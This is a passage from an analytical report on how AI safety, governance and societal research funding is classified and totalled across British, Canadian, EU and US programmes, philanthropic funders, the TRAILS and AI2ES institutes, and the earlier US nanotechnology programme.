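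| Mixed social and technical | Let communities steer a model in proportion to how strongly they feel; build reasoning about social norms into AI agents |

Searching these descriptions for technical terms would give the wrong answer. The Canadian study of simulated empathy is about "deceptive alignment", which in its summary means artificial care that wins people's trust when it shouldn't. In technical safety research, the phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training while it has other aims. The study is a psychology experiment worth funding, but it won't show whether a model is scheming.

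CIFAR's two largest single awards also combine law or social research with engineering. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, reports that each is worth C$700,000 over two years. In the first, computer scientists and legal scholars will build a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence. One director notes that a person's freedom may depend on whether a video is real. The second concerns Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak. Language models often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so its speakers' posts can be censored. The team will build the first tests of bias and safety for the language, with help from volunteers in Nigeria. Canada's International Development Research Centre is funding part of this second project.

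The Pidgin project is about bias, so the British institute would probably turn it down, but it is one of the largest AI safety awards in the Canadian programme.

These awards total about C$3.4 million. The total falls to C$2.4 million without the eight projects led by social scientists, and to C$1 million if the two mixed networks are also excluded. The programme also pays for technical research through the British-led Alignment Project, whose recipients include four Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta. CIFAR's contribution is included in both the British £27 million and the Canadian C$27 million, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

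### The European Union and the two ELSAs

The European Union's AI Office has an AI safety unit, and Araujo and colleagues list the office among the bodies that resemble safety institutes. They put its setup funding at €46.5 million. But the office regulates the whole European AI market, so much of that money probably pays for staff and enforcement, and counting the sum as safety research would be a mistake.

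EU research money comes mainly through Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021 to 2027, which aims to include the social sciences and humanities across its projects. Officials flag the calls that need these disciplines, and the European Commission monitors how far researchers from them take part. This monitoring records who does the work but reveals little about its subject. An economist who forecasts sales of a surgical robot counts as social-science participation, while a computer scientist who measures racial bias in a hiring model doesn't. The tracking can help show whether these disciplines are underrepresented, but it can't provide a total for ELSI research on AI, let alone for safety.

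Some member states still use the older label. The Dutch Research Council has funded ELSA Labs, where researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens work together on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. One of the labs studies military AI. A foundation worried about autonomous weapons might well count that lab's work as safety research, even though it is funded under the ELSA label.

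Horizon Europe also funds a network called ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which is unrelated to the Dutch labs. It works on making machine learning robust, private and open to human control, and most of that work is technical safety research. Anyone who searches a European grants database for "ELSA" and files all the results under ethics will misclassify this network.

### Whose label is it?

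The best test is to look for similar research under different labels. The British and Canadian programmes offer several cases.

| Subject | Responsible AI UK ("responsible AI") | UK AI Security Institute ("systemic AI safety") | CIFAR ("AI safety") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and law | Training lawyers to deal with AI | AI agents in judicial decisions | AI-generated evidence |
| Misinformation | Young refugees' skills | Public disorder during security incidents | Corrections in English and French |
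| Simulated empathy | International standards | No project among the first 20 | Effects on medical judgement |
| Bias and equality | Designing AI for equality | Outside the remit since February 2025 | Nigerian Pidgin |

In Britain and Canada, the label depends mostly on the job that the government gave to the body running the programme. Research on AI in the courtroom is treated as a safety problem in Toronto and as a question of responsibility in Southampton, though nothing about the subject explains the difference. The projects in each row do differ in detail, and the British institute leans towards emergencies and infrastructure. Content matters mainly at the next stage, when a safety institute decides which social questions to take on. Britain and Canada made opposite decisions about whether to include bias.

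The official label is therefore a poor filter for compiling a national total. In Britain, it would include the systemic safety grants, along with the social studies they fund, and exclude all £35 million of Responsible AI UK. If even a tenth of that programme should count as safety research, the total would miss £3.5 million, nearly as much as the first phase of the systemic grants.

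## How do philanthropic safety funders count governance research?

Philanthropic safety funders count a grant as safety spending if it might prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, whether the grant pays a lawyer or a programmer. They often pay for governance and technical research out of the same fund, and their published totals seldom show how much went to each.

### What the funders pay for

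Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than any other funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its main AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

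Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, covered six governance subjects: technical AI governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong. Coefficient excluded governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. A legal scholar could therefore apply for money to study who is liable when a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, but would probably get nothing to study who is liable when a hiring model discriminates, though a government would call both projects ELSI research.

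Technical AI governance, the first of the six subjects, overlaps with technical safety research. Coefficient's examples include model evaluations and the cybersecurity of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Funding for a programmer who writes tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore count as either governance or technical spending, depending on which call for proposals she applied to.

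Much of what the call offered to fund isn't research. Coefficient invited proposals for fellowships, mentorship programmes, conferences, a database of AI incidents and organisations' general running costs. Adding up its governance grants would therefore give a total for governance work, of which research is an unknown share.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, describes his priorities. They include laws and institutions, such as liability rules, labelling requirements and committees with a veto, and engineering, such as controls built into computer chips. They also include off-switches, which would need both engineering and a law on who may use them. In 2023, SFF funded both the Centre for the Governance of AI and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

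The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants, with a median of about $25,000 for AI safety. EA Funds, which ran it, announced in 2026 that it was closing the fund after more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Its successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*, groups technical safety and governance together as its primary focus. It also supports advocacy, so it can fund both campaigns for new laws and research on whether those laws would work. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with totals by cause area, which could show governance's share for the first time if EA Funds counts governance separately.

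The Future of Life Institute funds safety fellowships and governance research through separate programmes. It pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in "AI existential safety", and in 2024 it called for proposals to design global institutions that would govern artificial general intelligence. According to Granted AI, a grants listing service, the designs had to suit a world with no such projects, one, or several, and the institute selected six proposals. Adding up the governance calls would give a governance total for this funder, as long as every governance grant came through one of them.

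Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, makes a different division. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* separates policy from research. Policy includes discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Research includes tests of what AI systems can do, as well as work on the "broader societal implications of rapid AI progress". Anyone who took Longview's "research" to mean technical research would therefore count some social research as technical.

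### Adding up the money

An independent overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, defines AI safety as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. This definition includes governance research but excludes work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. The overview lists the Centre for the Governance of AI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as places to do "non-technical" AI safety work, but it gives no separate funding total for them.

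Most of its figures come from the funders' grant databases. It excludes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice, and omits Longview because much of Longview's money also seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. For 2023, it lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million in total.

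AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the overview estimates it by multiplying a guess at the number of people working on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. This gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is now out of date, since it assumes Anthropic has 164 employees.

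The overview's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, excluding the companies. The newest count, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, covers giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The table compares the two and includes Coefficient Giving's own figures from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A dash means the source has no clear figure.

| Funder ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
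|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, as others count it | 46 | 63.6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, its own figures | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 13.2 | 35 | 30 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4 | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | 5 | – | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | 60 | 350 |

The top row shows Coefficient's giving growing more than sixfold between 2024 and 2025, but by Coefficient's own account it roughly doubled. Most of the difference comes from 2024, for which the overview lists $63.6 million and Coefficient reports $168 million. The overview used the grants in a public database at the start of 2025, while Coefficient counted everything it had committed to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which is probably a wider category. Using Coefficient's figure would raise the overview's total for the whole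 field from $111 million to about $216 million.

The bulletin's clear entries add up to about $540 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Both sums include some double counting because funders give to one another. Many of the 2026 figures are also guesses, such as Longview's $350 million, which is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first.

The 2026 sum also seems to use a broader definition of AI safety. It includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and how AI affects young people. The overview would have left out most research on that last subject. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation with $100 million planned for 2026, counts work on the welfare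 of AI systems, which concerns harm *to* AI, as AI safety. The bulletin has no column for governance, so the newest count doesn't show governance's share any better than the older one did.

### University research

The overview's estimate for universities ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure counts only academics with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and from which many of these funders came. The high figure also includes other academics. Its final estimate is about $1 million, on the reasoning that philanthropists already fund most of the university groups known for AI safety, so the total already includes those groups' work under the donors' names.

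One could reasonably argue for a much larger number. Universities do a great deal of research on transparency, robustness and the safe training of AI systems without calling it AI safety. Even if you counted only a small fraction of each project, the total might be comparable to everything the philanthropists give. Choosing $1 million in effect restricts "academic AI safety" to researchers who already use the label.

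One government programme did use it. In 2023 and 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme responded to a complaint that researchers test machine learning systems on a fixed set of examples, which reveals little about how the systems will behave in unfamiliar conditions. It called for better ways to monitor a system for surprises, and sometimes for methods to reverse-engineer a model and find faults that no outside test would reveal.

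Everything in that description is technical safety research. A study of liability law or international inspections would have had little chance of funding, whether or not the rules explicitly excluded it. So although Open Philanthropy counts governance as safety, its joint programme with NSF focused on technical work. The overview lists $10 million from NSF for 2024 in addition to Open Philanthropy's own grants, so its total may count part of the joint money twice.

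### Counting people instead of dollars

A companion headcount from 2025 does separate technical from non-technical work. By its count, the field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022, of whom 100 were non-technical, to about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 500 were non-technical. The non-technical share therefore rose from 25 to 45 per cent.

Not all of the 500 do governance research. The headcount sorts 45 non-technical organisations by their main activity, and those labelled "research" employ 161 of the 489 people listed. Another 79 work for advocacy groups, including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. The European AI Office, whose main job is to enforce a law, employs 50. But the "research" category also leaves out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose 40 staff are counted under "governance".

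The list also includes people whom the funding overview would leave out. It counts 15 staff each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study how AI affects society today, and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A member of the Leverhulme centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work related to the governance of transformative AI. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought his group had about 18 technical staff, but the list counts 10.

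Applying the 45 per cent to spending would be wrong because technical researchers probably account for a larger share of spending than of staff. They often earn higher salaries and need expensive computing.

### The Georgetown grants

The best-documented governance grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms the founding grant in January 2019, of $55 million over five years. An $8 million grant followed in January 2021, which Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, also records. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.92 million. CSET gives its last increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant, and the total as over $100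 million for 2019 to 2025.

Open Philanthropy listed all three grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", alongside its technical safety grants. It believed that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and that good advice could correct this. It also worried that CSET might prompt premature regulation. CSET's own goals were less specific to AI risk. It planned to follow new technologies in the countries that concern American policymakers, brief officials, and train people for government jobs. Because CSET covers emerging technologies in general, starting with AI, even a funder who thinks all governance research is safety research might hesitate to count all of the money.

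According to the overview, Open Philanthropy has made about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017. If that total includes the Georgetown grants, they make up 30 per cent of it. If it doesn't, adding them brings the total to about $438 million, and they make up 23 per cent. The full governance share must be higher, because Open Philanthropy also funded other governance groups. In 2023, for example, it gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and makes forecasts. The headcount lists 20 of Epoch's 25 staff as non-technical.

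A separate 2026 tally tried to measure governance funding directly. It found $18.4 million in governance grants in 2023 and $24.6 million in technical safety grants, which would make governance 43 per cent of the two combined. But it lists only $3.6 million for governance in 2021, when Georgetown alone was awarded $46.9 million. The tally classes Georgetown's CSET as governance and describes the centre's founding grant as the largest governance grant of that period, so the yearly figures evidently leave out the 2021 awards. They therefore can't show how governance funding changed over those years.

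Large grants like these also distort annual totals. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. CSET's founding grant that January was larger than this estimate, so 80,000 Hours must have spread it over several years or left out at least part of it. The three grants come to about $15 million a year if spread evenly over 2019 to 2025. If counted by award date, they add $55 million to 2019, $47 million to 2021 and nothing to 2023, when CSET was still spending the money.

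Outsiders cannot work out the share of Coefficient Giving's recent grants that goes to governance from the published totals. Its $351 million for 2025 is for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which leaves out governance. Yet a Coefficient post gives $68 million over three years for Epoch as an example of how its grants are growing, and also mentions a new head of AI policy in Washington. The bulletin's $400 million comes from public grants in two funds, and the main one pays for governance. The $49 million difference, 12 per cent of the bulletin's total, is not a reliable measure of governance funding, because the bulletin misses grants that Coefficient did not publish and the second fund is for global catastrophic risks in general.

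### Where philanthropic safety stops

CSET has other donors, who don't necessarily think they are paying for AI safety. In October 2024 the Hewlett Foundation gave it $275,000 for general support. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes the centre's work as analysis of the "security implications of emerging technologies" and mentions the future of work, military uses of AI and competition between countries, but doesn't use the word "safety". General support pays for whatever an organisation does, so Hewlett and Coefficient could be paying the same analyst. A search of grant descriptions for "AI safety" would miss Hewlett's share of the analyst's salary, and would find Coefficient's only if it included Coefficient's heading on AI risks.

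Coefficient funds some work on AI and society separately from safety. Its 2026 call *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offers $10 million to $30 million for research and policy work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The funding does not cover building medical AI tools, and Coefficient asks for particular attention to risks as well as benefits. The American research plan would put such work under ELSI. Coefficient puts it under global health, so a study it funded on how AI might harm patients in Kenya would probably not appear in its safety total.

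People who compile totals don't always keep to this boundary. The overview's notes list Britain's £8.5 million for systemic AI safety as forthcoming AI safety funding. The overview's definition excludes disinformation, but one of the first projects the British scheme chose was the Alan Turing Institute's study of disinformation during security incidents. Applying the definition to each grant would exclude that study, unless its link to public disorder made the risk severe enough to count.

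## What does a trustworthy-AI institute spend its money on?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) uses one $20 million federal award to pay for computer science, psychology, governance research and teaching. Of the 17 small projects it chose between September 2024 and August 2026, eight are mainly social science, six are technical and three are on governance. Public records don't show how TRAILS divides most of the award.

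TRAILS opened in May 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made the award, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps fund it. NIST calls TRAILS the first institute of its kind to combine participatory design, technology and governance.

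The institute's link to safety is the idea that people should trust an AI system only as far as it deserves. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), director Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, warns that people who trust AI too much may give up power to systems that don't act in their interest. Those who trust it too little miss out on tools that could help them. Excessive trust resembles the worry about losing control of AI that safety research began with. Too little trust is mostly a problem for those who want people to adopt AI, but a study of trust usually covers both.

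### Four strands of research

TRAILS's *Research* names Katie Shilton, a Maryland specialist in the ethics of technology, as the leader of participatory design, one of the institute's four research strands. Participatory design means letting the people a system will affect help design it. In *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), from UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute that helps run TRAILS, Shilton describes a survey of where in the world this happens. Her team searched academic papers and YouTube videos and recorded who took part and what came of it. The survey is social science, although TRAILS says the strand also creates new AI technology.

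Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at Maryland, leads the strand on methods and metrics. According to the official abstract, republished on the federal award data site HigherGov, this strand is meant to produce algorithms that make AI more transparent, and tools that make it more robust and help people understand how it works. It is the strand closest to technical safety research. By 2025, TRAILS researchers had built tools for testing whether generative AI is trustworthy, and a later project aimed to make them more widely available.

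David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University who studies how people make decisions under risk, leads the work on "sense-making", or how people understand AI systems and decide whether to trust them. According to the abstract, his strand uses psychological tests and experiments. He and Valerie Reyna, who studies human judgement at Cornell, have won two of the institute's small grants, one on false health information and one on how people react when AI fails.

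Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs, leads the institute's work on participatory governance. In George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023), she argues that trust and accountability require participation. Her strand covers how policymakers can encourage participation and how governments regulate data and technology. According to the abstract, ethnographers will also study TRAILS itself to record how its engineers' choices affect governance.

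Sorting the four strands by their leaders' departments would misclassify two of them. An ethics specialist leads a strand that builds technology, and an engineer leads one that is largely psychology.

### The seed grants

TRAILS's seed grants are the best public sample of what it funds. They help researchers start a project and then look for larger sums elsewhere.

| Round | Grants | Total | Size of each grant |
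|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | about $1.5 million | about $190,000 on average |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $115,000 to $150,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | just over $750,000 | $50,000 to $150,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | just over $515,000 | $40,000 to $160,000 |

The four rounds add up to about $3.45 million, or 17 per cent of the $20 million. TRAILS's *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, which first appeared in a student newspaper, lists the totals for earlier years but leaves out the September 2024 round, so a total based on it would be $685,000 too low.

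The next table classifies the 17 projects in the last three rounds, using the descriptions TRAILS published in 2024, 2025 and August 2026. As before, a project is technical if its success would change a model or tool, and governance if its success would change a rule or decision. It is social science if it mainly measures how people think or behave. The last column gives the closest alternative category where there is a serious one.

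| Round | Project | Main kind | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | How people judge false health information from AI | Social science | |
| 2024 | Learning algorithms for safer self-driving vehicles | Technical | |
| 2024 | Adapting AI tools for maths teaching to music, art and physical education | Technical | Education |
| 2024 | Simulating how social media platforms spread information in a crisis | Social science | Technical |
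| 2024 | A guide for university teams that build things with language models | Governance | Education |
| 2025 | Software that lets the public audit language models | Technical | |
| 2025 | How young people and families think about AI in learning | Social science | Education |
| 2025 | Harder tests of how well models answer questions about images | Technical | |
| 2025 | Public competitions to find flaws in AI models | Social science | Technical |
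| 2025 | What AI governance can learn from older safety systems | Governance | |
| 2025 | How potential jurors judge similarity in AI copyright cases | Social science | Governance |
| 2025 | Language models and evacuation decisions in the Los Angeles wildfires | Technical | Social science |
| 2026 | How to rebuild trust after AI failures | Social science | |
| 2026 | A certificate in responsible AI for public health | Social science | Education |
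| 2026 | How people express trust in AI in their own words | Social science | Technical |
| 2026 | Vision-language models for safer drones | Technical | |
| 2026 | How local governments put AI principles into practice | Governance | |

None of the 17 is mainly ethics, meaning argument about what people ought to do. That is surprising for an institute whose launch announcement promised AI "driven by ethics, human rights" and the views of marginalised communities. Ethics appears mostly as something psychologists measure. The project on AI failures, for example, uses reports from the AI Incident Database to study how people's values affect whom they hold responsible. It might show that two groups blame different parties for the same accident, but not which group is right. Critics are therefore mistaken if they assume that the non-technical half of such an institute is moral philosophy.

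The count of six technical projects depends on some borderline classifications. It would fall to four if the teaching tools and the wildfire project were classified differently, and rise to nine if it included every project with "technical" in the last column.

Two of the 2025 projects show how hard it can be to separate technical research from social science, since both concern ordinary people attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. Adam Aviv, Jan Tolsdorf and Michelle Mazurek are writing open-source software for these attacks, so their project is technical. Lovely-Frances Domingo and her colleagues are running competitions in which people report vulnerabilities and biases, mainly to study how taking part changes people's trust in AI. That makes the project social science, even though a company could use the reports to fix its model.

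The wildfire project is harder to classify. TRAILS introduces it as a way to ensure that the safety information language models extract during a disaster is trustworthy, but the fuller description is about how people used news, social networks, government updates and language models to decide whether to leave. The data could support a paper on model errors or one on human behaviour, and the researchers may well write both.

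Not every technical project is about safety either. Getting a teaching tool to work for music lessons extends what AI can do. The harder image questions might too, because developers can use any good test to improve their models. The projects on vehicles, audits and drones have a much clearer safety purpose.

### Drones and local government

The drone project won its grant in the same round as the study of local governments, and TRAILS describes both in terms of trust. Nan Wu and Peng Wei at George Washington University want drones to run small vision-language models, which interpret camera images and reason about them in words. Their team plans to shorten the delay before the drone decides what to do, then test the system in detailed simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. Wu points out that a slow decision by a drone can hurt somebody, whereas a slow answer from a chatbot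 is only inconvenient.

Joseph Dunne, Shilton and Jwan Khisro are instead doing case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C. They want to know how officials define trustworthy AI, involve the public and handle accountability, and they plan to write practical guidance for cities and counties. Dunne says the D.C. government is very interested in using AI to become more efficient, and it agreed to take part before TRAILS had approved the proposal.

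A rule that counted only technical safety research would include the drone project and exclude the local government project. But a philanthropic safety funder that pays for governance research would probably turn down both, because neither a delivery drone crash nor a badly run city chatbot is likely to cause a global catastrophe. Both projects also have uses apart from safety, since fast, reliable models would help delivery companies and good guidance would help cities adopt AI sooner.

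We can't tell which project costs more, because TRAILS gives only the range of grants for the round. Either could have received $40,000 or $160,000. Across the whole sample, the published ranges and totals show only that the six technical projects received between about $425,000 and $910,000 of the $1.95 million in these three rounds, or 22 to 47 per cent.

Seed grants can also lead to money that never passes through TRAILS. Broniatowski says the project on teaching tools led to a series of grants and eventually to $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton Family foundations for maths teaching. (TRAILS places the project in a first round in the autumn of 2024, but its description matches the music, art and physical education project from that September's second round.) A researcher who credited the $4.5 million to a "trustworthy AI" institute would add more to a safety total than TRAILS has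 spent on all its seed grants, even though the money is for teaching maths.

### Teaching, outreach and administration

NSF judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", or benefits to society, and TRAILS funds such work through a separate set of grants. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards* lists the winners from March 2026. Each received up to $25,000, so the awards cost at most $275,000 in total.

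Nine of the 11 are for education and outreach. They include summer camps for high school students in Baltimore and Washington, lessons on AI for social studies teachers to use, and training for public librarians. Elizabeth Morgan of Morgan State will show families of children in special education how AI tools can help them argue for the support their children need. This is useful work, but few people would call it AI safety research.

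The other two are closer to the institute's research. Brandeis Marshall, who runs DataedX Group, is making a toolkit for small organisations to assess the risks of the AI they use. Shilton and María Isabel Magaña are working out how to tell whether a participatory AI project has succeeded, and will publish case studies.

Some Broader Impact Awards also fund research, however, and some seed grant money goes to education. One Broader Impact Award pays for a trial of an AI reading tutor, with one adult for every four children, that will measure whether the children read better. Another pays Jordan Boyd-Graber to create a game show in which teams write questions and compare people with machines, much as his seed project on image questions does. The seed grant for public health pays a team to develop a four-course certificate, which is at least as much teaching as research.

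Spending on student researchers is just as hard to classify, because the students do real research but the purpose is to train them. TRAILS (2026) offered undergraduates ten weeks of research at Maryland that summer, with a stipend of $8,000 each. Ten students would cost $80,000 in stipends, about three times the largest Broader Impact Award. TRAILS has also held workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill, which a philanthropic funder might reasonably count as governance spending.

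Administration is the least visible cost. TRAILS has a managing director and support staff at two of the universities, but it doesn't publish what it spends on them. Universities also normally take a share of a federal grant to pay for buildings, accounting and other overheads. The cost of the research projects therefore won't add up to the full $20 million.

### A trustworthy-AI institute for the weather

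The word "trustworthy" in an institute's name is a poor guide to how much social research it does. In 2020 NSF funded AI2ES, an institute at the University of Oklahoma for research on trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography. It received roughly $20 million over five years, about the same as TRAILS, but spent it on very different work.

*AI2ES* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2024) describes research, most of it technical, on AI, environmental science and risk communication. The institute's scientists have been testing whether AI weather models that run up to 1,000 times faster than conventional ones capture storm fronts and extreme heat. They have also worked on forecasts of hail, tornadoes, harmful algae and the cold spells that stun sea turtles.

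Some of the methods would interest safety researchers who don't study weather. Researchers often explain an image model's decision with a map of the parts of the picture it relied on, but different techniques give very different maps of the same decision. The AI2ES team built two artificial datasets with known correct maps to check which techniques got them right. Other members found that a standard statistical technique can protect a model when an attacker corrupts some of its training data. The national AI research plan lists such attacks under safety and security, and Bengio and colleagues list understanding how models work internally as an open problem in safety.

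AI2ES also does some social and ethical research. Its risk communication team studies how weather forecasters decide whether to rely on AI guidance about hail or coastal fog. The team argues that trustworthiness is in practice a judgement each user makes in a particular situation, so a forecaster may distrust a model that meets every official standard. Other researchers have classified the kinds of bias that can affect environmental data. The institute also helped a community college in Texas set up a five-course award in AI.

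A search for "trustworthy AI" awards would return both AI2ES and TRAILS, which together total about $40 million. Counting all of that as safety research would include a lot of meteorology. But excluding AI2ES as a weather project would leave out work on explaining and protecting models that may be closer to technical safety than much of what TRAILS funds with its seed grants.

NSF did not renew the Oklahoma institute's funding in 2025. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that the institute got an extra year to finish spending the original grant. Dividing the $20 million evenly over the planned five years would therefore assign some of it to the wrong years.

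### What the award records show

Federal records show clearly when the government committed money to TRAILS. According to HigherGov, NSF obligated an initial $2.25 million in June 2023 and a total of $17,190,049 by September 2025. The award runs until the end of May 2028. Counting the announced $20 million instead of the amount obligated by September 2025 would therefore have made a funding total about $2.8 million higher.

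The records show little about what the money bought. They put it all in a single spending category, "grants, subsidies, and contributions", which describes only the form of the payment. They give no figure for any of the four strands, or for education or administration. The budget table attributes all of the money to an NSF account, so NIST's contribution doesn't appear separately. The table adds up to only $7.6 million, less than half of what NSF had obligated, and HigherGov doesn't explain the difference.

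The listed location is also misleading. HigherGov lists a single postcode in College Park, Maryland, as the place of work, although the partners include universities in Washington and New York State. Someone comparing research spending by state would credit all the money to Maryland. A full list of the University of Maryland's payments to the other universities would correct this, but it wouldn't show what they did with the money. George Washington University, for example, has both the drone engineers and the leader of the governance strand.

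The government's annual report on the AI institutes adds little detail about spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) gives one sum a year for each institute that the Department of Agriculture funds, but only a link to the award page for those that NSF funds. One of the Agriculture-funded institutes, a farming institute at Washington State University, received $8 million in 2023 and was due $4 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. The law requires some of the institutes to address ethics and safety, but the report has no column for either.

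The seed grants and Broader Impact Awards total about $3.7 million, so more than $16 million of the $20 million has no public breakdown by project. Seed funding has also fallen, which Broniatowski attributes to TRAILS moving from exploring new ideas to sustained investment in areas that have done well. TRAILS has not published what it spends on each of those areas, so the seed grants are probably becoming a poorer guide to its overall spending.

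## What happened when the nanotechnology programme separated safety from societal research?

From fiscal year 2005 until about 2021, the US nanotechnology programme reported safety research separately from research on ethics, law and society. Government auditors checked the safety figures twice in that time. Each time, they found that about 18 per cent of the projects were not mainly about safety, or not clearly so. Their examples of these projects were mostly useful applications of nanotechnology, such as water filters, and included no ethics research. The programme has since merged the two subjects again, so its latest budget gives no separate figure for safety.

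### From one category to two

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Materials can behave differently at this size. Copper becomes transparent, and gold, which is normally inert, becomes a catalyst. So a material that is safe in ordinary form may not be safe as tiny particles, some of which can enter cells and perhaps cross from the blood into the brain.

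The National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federal nanotechnology research since 2001. It has no research budget of its own, so its totals are sums of what the agencies report, as are NITRD's totals for computing. A law of December 2003 required it to set up program component areas. Six of the first seven were for developing the technology, and the seventh, "societal dimensions", combined toxicology, ethics, law and education. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academies review of the initiative, lists research on environmental, health and safety effects first among that category's three subtopics.

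As concern about the risks grew, the agencies agreed to report the safety part separately, starting in fiscal year 2005. In December 2007 the National Science and Technology Council made the two parts full categories in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Strategic Plan* (2007), "to better understand and manage" the investment. The first, "environment, health, and safety", was for research "primarily directed at" understanding the effects of nanotechnology on people and nature, and at assessing and managing the risks. Under this primary-purpose rule, an award counts if risk is its main subject. The second, "education and societal dimensions", covered ethical, legal, social and economic research, along with school materials, technical training and public outreach.

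In fiscal year 2006, federal agencies reported $37.7 million for environmental, health and safety research and $35.7 million for education and ethical, legal and societal issues (ELSI), out of about $1.35 billion for all nanotechnology. These figures come from *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. Safety research alone was 2.8 per cent of the total, and the two categories together were 5.4 per cent.

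The higher figure overstates research funding because it includes money for schools and training, and nobody reported how much of the $35.7 million that was. If it was half, safety and ELSI research together made up 4.1 per cent. NITRD's old category for the social side of computing had the same problem.

### The 2008 audit

Five senators asked GAO to examine the safety figures. The Wilson Center, the think tank that later audited the AI Action Plan, had already questioned their accuracy and kept a separate inventory of research on nanotechnology's risks. GAO noted the centre's doubts but did its own count from the agencies' project lists.

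The auditors chose five agencies that accounted for 96 per cent of the reported safety funding. They collected abstracts, grant applications and other documents for all 119 projects that these agencies had counted as safety research in 2006. Team members reviewed the projects independently to reduce bias. When they doubted a classification, they discussed it with the agency and accepted it if the agency could support it.

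GAO concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These projects had received $6.5 million, which GAO's text rounds up to about $7 million, or 18 per cent of the money. Many of them used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. NSF had counted work on better filters for water and gases, and on treating contaminated soil, as risk research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers at work, had done the same with sensors that detect toxic gas. Such sensors can make a factory safer, but developing them doesn't show whether the nanomaterials inside them are dangerous.

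NSF funded 20 of the 22 projects and NIOSH funded the other two. Misclassified projects made up about 30 per cent of NSF's reported safety funding and none of that from NIH, NIST or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). NSF supports research of every kind, so it had many more projects that could plausibly fit several categories.

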